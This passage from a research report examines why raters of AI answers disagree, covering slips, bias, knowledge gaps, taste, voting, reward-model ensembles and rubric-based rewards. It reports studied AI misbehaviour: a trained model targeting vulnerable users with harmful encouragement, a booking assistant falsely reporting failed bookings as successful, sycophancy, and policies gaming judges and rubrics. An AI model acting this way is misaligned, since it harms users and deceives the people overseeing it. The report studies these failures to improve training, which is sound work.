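The 79% figure doesn't show that particular answers had a shared cultural basis. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two answers with majority support. Participants' written reasons do support a shared cultural basis in a few cases. The finding that people accepted more than one answer in 70% of judgements is more secure, and a forced choice between two answers would have hidden it.

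### Can a policy exploit disagreement?

A policy can exploit only rating errors, so it can't exploit a disagreement in which nobody is wrong. It can still gain reward from disagreement by serving the larger group, telling each user what they want to hear, or finding the users who are easiest to please.

If the raters judged well, a policy that serves the larger group doesn't exploit any error in their labels. It serves the minority less well because the developer pooled the labels and trained one policy for everyone. The choice of raters also matters. If 60% of raters but only 30% of users want detail, the policy will suit most users badly even if every label is sincere.

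In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that the preference for validating answers differed greatly between datasets. They used a judge model to rate how strongly each answer validated what the user had said. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 percentage points. For the same kind of claim, raters in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries, favoured the less validating answer by 2.3 points. The datasets also differed in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the choice of raters may explain only part of the contrast.

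A policy that has information about its users can tell each of them what they want to hear. If users split 60–40 over response length, one style can please at most 60% of them, while a policy that knows each user's taste can please them all. This is a gain, because users are right about what they like. If they split over a factual question, the same method earns approval by confirming some users' mistakes, which is exploitation.

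Approval of answers that mirror users' political views is harder to classify. Shapira and colleagues warn that such mirroring can contribute to echo chambers. The approval comes from an error if the developer wants answers that also present other views, but not if the developer wants answers that share the user's outlook.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on about 3,300 messages in which a user invited agreement that the model should have withheld. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Including an earlier conversation also increased it, even when the conversation was with a different person, so the models weren't simply matching the user's known views. The experiment shows that personalisation can increase inappropriate agreement, but it doesn't show that preference training caused the effect.

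The clearest case of exploitation is a model finding the users who are easiest to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge such as taking drugs. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but a small group gave it to answers that encouraged the urge. The model's input described each user's character.

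Even when only 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A policy that had to treat all users alike would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%. Because the model could tell the two groups apart, it could gain approval from the smaller one without losing any from the other. In the data, these users look like a minority with unusual tastes, but their ratings are errors if the target is what they would want after reflection, or what is good for them.

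The usual checks worked poorly. With 2% of users vulnerable, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change. Mixing safety data into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the examples. Using a judge model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In another, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the assistant began to talk users out of booking.

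The study had no real users and language models supplied the ratings, so it doesn't show how many people would reward such answers. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can exploit only weaknesses common enough to raise its average reward. Raters who write their own prompts are an exception, since their messages reveal something about them.

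### Remedies and their costs

Clearer instructions help when raters understand the task differently. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot and checking whether a better explanation of the task would have prevented each disagreement. If raters differ in taste, telling them to prefer short answers will produce agreement, but only because they are now reporting the developer's taste.

When the user's prompt is unclear, the policy can respond with a clarifying question or with an answer that covers several readings. The grader may score these differently. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a judge model's scores averaged 8.5 out of 10 for answers that covered several readings and 6.9 for clarifying questions.

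Another option is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such models on a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. With a model that predicted a spread, this fell to 13% when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range. That model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

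This caution makes sense when a low score signals harm. Applied to taste, it would penalise any answer that some people dislike and favour bland ones. The spread is also hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues' models could tell a pair that divided raters from one on which they agreed 58% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training these models also required several labels per pair, which costs more.

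The developer still has to decide which differences belong in the spread. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps differences in how highly raters score each answer, provided they agree on which is better, and filters out judgments that conflict with that order as errors. Such a rule could treat the cook's preference for two sentences as an error.

Personalisation avoids the need for one answer to suit everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that learns a policy for many overlapping groups from one comparison per user. It matches the minimum distortion of Gölz and colleagues within every group at once, and does better when a group's members share a favourite. They tested it on comparisons simulated from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged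 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

For the same accuracy, this requires about 25 times as many comparisons in total for a group containing 2% of users as for a group containing half of them. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to each. A policy that can adapt to users can learn to flatter or manipulate them, so it is safer to personalise length and technical level than claims of fact. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends that models adapt to how users see themselves while still offering constructive guidance.

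If everyone has to get the same policy, the developer can at least choose the voting rule deliberately. Nash learning follows a majority's first choice better than the Borda count does, but the resulting policy would still leave out the Pell Grant. Asking raters to score how much each answer matters to them could reveal the students' greater need, because averaging scores recovers average value, which pooled choices can't. But people use rating scales differently, and anyone who wants more influence can exaggerate.

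## Tests that tell the four apart in real data

Slips, biases, knowledge gaps and differences in taste need different remedies, so a developer has to find out which of them a dataset contains. The agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which two raters choose the same answer, is the simplest figure to compute, but it can't show why raters disagree.

Suppose two randomly chosen raters agree on the rice question 68% of the time. Any of four causes could produce that rate: everyone means to choose the short answer but slips 20% of the time, 60% of raters know the correct storage time and the rest guess, headings mislead 80% of raters, or 80% of raters want the extra detail. Each splits the votes 80–20, which gives 68% agreement. If the headings misled everyone, agreement would be perfect and every label would be wrong.

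Comparing raters with experts doesn't tell the four causes apart. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of judge models matched the experts about 64% of the time. The about 30% of human labels that didn't match could come from any of the four causes.

### Splitting error into bias and noise

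Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use a standard formula to separate two components of error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an answer deserves 50 points out of 100 and three raters give it 60, 70 and 80. The average error is 20, so bias² is 400. The standard deviation is about 8.2, so noise² is about 67. The two add up to about 467, which is the average of the three squared errors.

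Measuring noise requires only several judgements of the same thing, but measuring bias also requires knowing the right answer. Noise here includes not only the random noise defined earlier, such as a judge's changes from one occasion to the next, but also lasting differences between judges, such as one being stricter than the others. Two cooks with different tastes would therefore add to it even if neither made a mistake.

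Preference data often have only one label per pair and no known right answer. Even with many labels and a known answer, splitting the error into bias² and noise² adds little for a single pair, because each label is either right or wrong. If 40% of raters choose the wrong answer, bias² is 0.16 and noise² is 0.24, whether those raters made careless mistakes or were all misled by headings. To separate the causes, a developer has to compare labels across occasions, raters and pairs, or change something, such as the headings, and see whether the labels change.

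### Six tests and the length example

Suppose raters choose the long rice answer over the short one 60% of the time, and the developer gives no credit for length or headings. The results in the last column are made up to show how the tests work together.

| Test | What a positive result suggests | What a negative result leaves open | Length example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater judges the pair again | Labels change: slips, or no settled view | Steady bias, lasting ignorance or taste | 82% of labels stay the same |
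| The developer changes the order, layout or wording | Labels follow the change: bias towards that feature | Any other cause, including other biases | Without headings, the long answer's share falls to 52% |
| The rater gets the missing fact or more time | Labels change: knowledge gap | Slips, bias or taste | With a table of storage times, the share falls to 50% |
| A comparable rater judges the pair | Raters differ: slips, taste, or a bias that only some have | A correct label, or a shared bias or knowledge gap | With the table and no headings, raters split 48–52 |
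| The rater gives a reason and checks it later | Rater rejects it: an error by their own standard | Taste, or a mistake the rater still believes | Most who chose the long answer still want the detail |
| The developer regresses labels on features | Labels lean towards a feature: bias or taste | Slips, or a feature nobody measured | Longer answers win more often at equal accuracy |

The repeated labels give an estimate of the slip rate. If raters have fixed views and slip independently with probability e, each rater's two labels match with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 82% implies that e is 10%. Without slips, the long answer would have won 62.5% of the votes instead of 60%, so slips did not cause its lead.

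Removing the headings lowered the long answer's share by 8 points, and supplying the storage times lowered it by 10. The developer can't just add these effects, because a rater may trust headings only when they can't check the figure. Making both changes lowered the share to 48%. The headings therefore added 8 points among raters without the table but only 2 among those who had it, so most of their effect depends on ignorance.

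If the slip rate stays at 10%, about 47.5% of these informed raters actually prefer the long answer. Their reasons, such as cooking for the whole week, suggest reasonable disagreement. The original 60–40 majority for the long answer has become a slight majority for the short one, which we could not have learned from any agreement rate.

### Repeated items and changed wording

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first two tests on existing data. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 cases to the person having no real preference, 14 to a preference constructed on the spot, 4 to confusion or inattention, and 1 to a real but unsettled view.

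These proportions describe only the large gaps, so they don't show how common each cause is in PRISM as a whole. The classification also relied on the researchers' judgement. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in the first group, reasoning that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about them.

To study changes in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. These are ratings of prompts, not preference labels for answers. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. People rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

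The direction of the changes helps to separate noise from bias. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). The individual changes largely cancelled out, as random noise would. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24.2% of raters gave scores that far apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording seemed consistently more alarming.

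PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so we can't tell how many of these gaps would have appeared with identical wording. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. A careful rater might see a real difference between the reactor requests, since only one mentions ignoring alarms. Ghafouri and colleagues also define a test that reverses the order of two answers, but they report no results from it.

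### What the 18.6% measures

The finding that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts uses a different measure. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance in random groups of that person's ratings

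A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio. They then repeatedly drew panels of five people from each half and from the full group, and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% appears to combine the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the less consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts. Many verdicts could also easily have gone either way, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

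A person with a high ratio may still judge well, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be carefully distinguishing requests for safety advice from requests for instructions. Someone who gives all five an 80 has a lower ratio but may be reacting only to the topic.

This could help explain why the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this difference as evidence that inconsistent judgements tend to be permissive. But people who treat every prompt on an alarming topic as harmful would also look consistent and give high ratings. Repeating identical prompts would help separate the two explanations.

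### Raters who check their own reasons

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can identify their own errors. Four annotators read 500 pairs of short texts and decided whether the first text implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one supported its label.

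One text said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the other said that it could cost as much as $5. One annotator decided that the first implied the second, but later rejected that explanation, as did the other three annotators. Another called the texts contradictory because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. That annotator also withdrew the explanation, although two colleagues accepted it.

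Annotators stood by 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 88.6%. A label counts as an error only if nobody who gave it still supports any of their explanations for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, about 15%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors in 37.6% of the text pairs, or 188 pairs. That figure must use a looser definition of error, because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 pairs.

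Removing the explanations that their writers no longer supported raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each text pair still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the variation remained. We would expect this if the original labels contained both errors and reasonable disagreement.

The study also shows that unpopularity is a weak sign of error. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how few people had chosen them and examined the 100 least popular. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers found 35 self-identified errors, and ranking by the votes of the four trained annotators found 42. A random selection would have found about 15, so unpopular labels were wrong more often than average, but most were not errors. Ranking by the other annotators' judgements of the explanations found 47, and ranking by the judgements of GPT-4, which also had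 access to the explanations, found 46.

Self-checking misses mistakes that people still believe. Of the 153 rejected explanations for the "neither" label, 92 were rejected only by the other annotators. The check may also be too strict, since reading colleagues' explanations may persuade people to change their minds even when they weren't wrong.

The method took each annotator about 26 hours for the first round and 15 for the second. *EVADE* (2025) explores using explanations written by language models instead, which should take less annotator time, but a model's explanation can't show what the person who gave the label was thinking. It is unknown whether the original method works as well for preference labels. Someone who chose a long answer because it looked thorough may still accept that reason a month later.

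### Experts who still disagree

Jafari and colleagues' study of three psychiatrists comes close to a test with comparable raters. The psychiatrists shared a professional background, used the same detailed scoring guide and spent 90 minutes practising together. Each then rated 360 model answers to mental health messages on eight criteria, using a five-point scale. Depending on the criterion, differences between the answers accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variance in individual ratings.

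The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. Random slips would not produce such a regular pattern.

Interviews suggested why one psychiatrist was stricter than the other. The stricter one gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but defensible views of what an AI should do, and that further discussion would not reveal a correct answer.

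The evidence supports reasonable disagreement, but does not rule out other causes. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would give the same score again. They explained their approach after rating, and their explanations may not fully match how they judged. A more specific instruction, such as one requiring an explicit reminder, might also have brought the scores together, though the psychiatrists could still have disagreed about whether the requirement was good.

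The low figures may overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in direct comparisons. The measure counts it as disagreement when one rater is stricter than another, even if both rank the answers in the same order. In a preference label, that strictness largely cancels out because the same rater judges both answers. A psychiatrist who gives almost every answer a 2 could still prefer one of two answers scored 2, but the scores would rarely show which.

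### Regressing labels on features

Regression can find patterns that are invisible in a single pair. For preference labels, a developer could fit:

log odds of choosing B = a × accuracy gap + b × usefulness gap + c × length gap

Each gap is B's value minus A's. A positive c means raters tend to prefer longer answers when accuracy and usefulness are equal. If the developer leaves out usefulness or measures it badly, c also includes the real benefits of longer answers.

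Revel and colleagues used a similar approach to study a reward model's scores. They distinguished two features that the training was meant to encourage, helpfulness and harmlessness, from 17 others such as eloquence. Their regression allowed for differences between prompts, and they removed features that overlapped too much with the rest so that they could separate the effects of those that remained.

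A judge model agreed with the human label 86% of the time when the reward model had agreed with that label both before and after training. When the reward model had disagreed both times, the judge model agreed with the human label only 34% of the time. Some of the labels in the second group are probably mistakes, but the disagreement may also come from a bias that the two models share and the raters don't.

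In Li and colleagues' regression of people's harm ratings, features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation, while the raters' characteristics explained about 2%, or 7% with interactions between those characteristics. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These patterns are evidence against purely random noise, but regression can't show whether experience of abuse makes people better at recognising harm or too quick to see it.

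### Where the tests fail

Raters who are consistently wrong pass several of the tests. Someone who always chooses the longer answer will give the same labels when shown the same pairs again, and will agree with other raters who have the same habit. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks also can't detect raters who understand "helpful" differently, if each applies their own meaning consistently. Finding a shared bias requires pairs with known answers, pairs in which the suspected feature has been deliberately changed, or raters who don't share the bias.

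Some labels also have more than one cause, such as when a rater trusts headings only because they don't know the storage time. Counting such a label as both bias and ignorance would overstate the total error.

No test can settle a dispute about the target standard. If a developer removes the headings from a long answer and it loses votes, the loss measures the effect of the headings. It doesn't measure the amount of bias, because some cooks may find headings useful for locating a storage time. Similarly, whether the psychiatrists' lenient scores were errors depends on whether an AI ought to remind users what it is, and more ratings can't answer that.

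Many datasets don't contain enough information to run the tests. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms partly because more widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, rating timestamps or variations in wording. Without rater identities, the total looks the same whether 60 raters out of 100 always choose the longer answer and 40 never do, or every rater chooses it 60% of the time. The first pattern suggests lasting differences between people, while the second suggests that each person's choice varies from pair to pair. Rater identities and ten labels per rater would make the two easy to distinguish.

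Developers can collect some of this information cheaply when they gather new labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 items adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but even 20 give only a rough estimate of one rater's slip rate. If the true rate is 10%, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 5% and 16%, so the repeats are more reliable for estimating noise across the whole dataset than for deciding which raters to remove.

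## Remedies applied to the wrong kind of judgement

A developer who skips these tests may choose a remedy for the wrong kind of error. Correcting the training loss for random flips does not correct labellers' shared taste for headings, and a correction for length bias can penalise detail that users actually want. Published tests of remedies seldom reveal such mismatches. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost every remedy for faulty automated rewards against only one kind of error, and that no remedy had been shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

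### Majority voting

Majority voting improves on a single rater only when raters are more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose three raters judge a pair independently and each has an 80% chance of picking the better answer. The majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If a misleading cue fools most people, so that each rater has only a 40% chance, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 25%.

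A real dataset is likely to contain both sorts of pair:

| Pairs with a misleading cue | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| 80% | 48% | 46% | 39% |
| All | 40% | 35% | 25% |

When 20% of pairs contain the cue, a vote of eleven raters is 12 points more accurate overall than a single rater, even though voting makes the labels on those pairs worse. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that voting had worked. But a policy that earns reward from the cue will use it more often, and once more than about 55% of pairs contain it, the vote is less accurate overall than a single rater.

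Storing only the majority verdict also increases the misleading answer's advantage. If all eleven votes go into the training data, the misleading answer wins 60% of them and its reward is 0.41 higher. If only the majority verdict goes in, it wins 75% of the time and the gap grows to 1.12. For a model that starts out producing the two answers equally often, training at β = 3 would then raise the misleading answer's share to 97% instead of 77%. If annotators split 60–40 over a matter of taste, storing only the majority verdict would underrepresent the minority in the same way.

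Voting can also fail when the votes come from the policy being trained. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy earned reward for matching the majority of its own answers. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### Nine judge models, about two votes

These calculations assume that voters make their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested that assumption on nine judge models from seven developers, using a standard formula from survey statistics:

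effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. On 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is known, the average correlation among nine judges was 0.44. The nine judges therefore supplied about two effective votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44). Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 99.5%. The best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, but a developer would need known answers to identify it.

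Kohli found similar correlations on three sets of questions about how short texts relate to each other. In one set, the judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The correct answer in that set was the one most of 100 people chose, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings, a problem RewardBench doesn't have.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. On the same set, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same one. Having the judges reason step by step raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped, and the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

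People also share errors, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten human labels contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This estimate is rough because it is based on labels drawn from a pool, not on tracking individual people, and it doesn't account for mistakes that most of the 100 people made.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble applies voting to reward models. The developer trains several models, then averages their scores or lowers the score when they disagree. Suppose each of five models has an error of its own and an error that all five share, both with a variance of 1. Averaging cuts the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more models cannot reduce it below 1.

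Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models help, but less when the models share the same initial training on text. They used ensembles of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. With the largest models, the chosen summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time when the five had separate initial training, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. When the five shared their initial training and differed only in a random seed during fine-tuning, the figure was 87.3%. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data decided the winners, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

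Training a policy against the ensembles exposed errors that their members shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in one dataset, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after training. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models scored general quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when the models scored factual accuracy. The ensembles did not reveal these errors because their members all made the same mistakes on answers unlike those in the training data.

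The members of such an ensemble also learn from the same labels, so random labelling errors can lead all five to overrate the same responses, and averaging their scores won't correct this.

Later designs are mostly meant to reduce the computation ensembles need or to make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several, including reward models that share most of their parameters and methods that average the parameters of separately trained models. Sharing more parameters saves computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that it leaves fewer independent errors to average out.

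### Filtering contested labels

A developer can discard pairs that divide raters, which removes some mistakes but also removes minority views. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, had three people judge 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Where the three disagreed, the researchers traced 2% of cases to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for a good answer. They had deliberately left "better" loosely defined, which probably increased the second share, but a filter on disagreement would still have removed very few mistakes.

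They therefore used a different filter for their cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. Eight reward models scored every pair, and the treatment depended on how many agreed with the human label:

- If none agreed, the researchers reversed the label. This affected about 7% of the data.
- If one to three agreed and the pair concerned harmlessness, they removed it, because both answers in such pairs were often bad. This affected roughly 8% of the data.
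- They kept everything else, including contested labels about helpfulness.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HH-Clean beat or tied one trained on the original labels on 77 of 100 prompts, according to GPT-4o. The model trained on HH-Clean also predicted 83% of test labels, up from 72%, but the researchers seem to have cleaned the test labels too, which would make them easier to predict.

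Reversing labels is riskier than removing them. The researchers examined labels that all eight reward models and most of their own annotators rejected. They judged 64% to be clear mistakes, but another 18% reflected subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds. Reversing those labels replaced one defensible preference with its opposite. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 pairs.

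The eight reward models may also share a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models often favored longer answers when most people preferred shorter ones. The committee could therefore unanimously overrule a careful rater who was right to choose the shorter answer, and GPT-4o might miss the harm if it has the same bias. Yeh and colleagues also suggest a safer use of the committee, which is to have raters recheck any label that every reward model rejects. Raters can then correct a misclick or keep a choice they meant. The paper also recommends a "both are bad" option so that raters don't have to invent a preference.

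### Experts on a question of value

Experts can correct a wrong storage time for rice, but their knowledge doesn't qualify them to decide how much detail other people should want. Suppose 60% of home cooks prefer the short answer, while 90% of food scientists prefer the long one because they find storage times interesting. If the model starts by giving short and long answers equally often, then after training at β = 1 it gives the long answer 40% of the time with the cooks' labels and 90% of the time with the scientists' labels.

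The change would make the labels less representative of the users, and factual knowledge would not have improved the choice. It would still look like an improvement in data quality, because the chance that two raters agree would rise from 52% to 82%.

Many questions combine facts and values. A food scientist can estimate the risk of eating five-day-old rice, but how much risk to accept to avoid wasting food is a question of values. The developer could have experts check the estimate and users judge whether the risk is acceptable. Experts may also disagree with each other, as Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists did. If a developer had hired only the strictest of them, one contestable view of what an AI should do would have become the standard, and the disagreement would not have been visible.

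### Personalisation for mistaken users

Personalisation suits cooks who want different amounts of detail, but it can do harm when users differ because some hold a false belief. Suppose 10% of users think that reheating makes rice safe to eat after it has been left out overnight. They choose an answer that agrees with them in 80% of comparisons, while everyone else chooses it in 10%.

If the developer pools the labels, the agreeing answer wins only 17% of votes. If the model starts out giving each answer equally often, training at β = 3 reduces the share of its responses that give this answer to less than 1%. If the developer instead trains on each group's labels separately, the mistaken group gets the false answer 98% of the time.

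Pooling ratings is a crude way to handle differences in taste, but here it lets well-informed users protect mistaken ones. Seeing the evidence before they rate would help the mistaken users more.

### New graders bring new errors

Replacing raters with judge models and rubrics removes misclicks and fatigue, but it introduces errors in the judge's verdicts and gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One judge model supplied the reward, and three stronger ones checked the results without affecting training.

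The weaker training judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the three checkers on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the policy had just begun to satisfy according to its training judge, and measured how often all three checkers rejected that verdict:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
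|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many such errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer never stated, or accepted content that was only related to the topic. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

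The stronger judge didn't correct for the rubric's flaws, however. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that something undesirable was absent. For example, a rice rubric that gives a point for including a storage time would reward a wrong time as much as a correct one if the judge checks only that a time is given.

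The evidence for lower quality comes only from judge models, which may penalize long answers more than patients would, and the researchers trained only once in each setting. Better judges may also change the problem rather than solve it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that got undeservedly high scores from both those judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation.

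### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random selection of criteria at each training step. The remaining criteria are the same for all answers to a given prompt, so the answers' scores stay comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the "well organised" criterion then gets credit for it only some of the time.

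Qwen models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to measure their quality on other questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised average quality late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. Dropping the same share did not improve the smallest model on medicine, and dropping 60% when training the 8-billion-parameter model on medicine was slightly worse than dropping none.

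Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, quality fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping training early would have worked better, since the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when quality has peaked.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without stronger judges. The policy writes answers given the rubric, and the developer measures the probability that the same policy assigns to those answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' score.

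Dropout is less effective when a rubric repeats criteria. If two criteria require the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results by grouping similar criteria and dropping each group together. But neither version can add a criterion that the rubric lacks. If no criterion checks whether the storage time for rice is correct, a policy can make up a storage time at every step without losing any reward.
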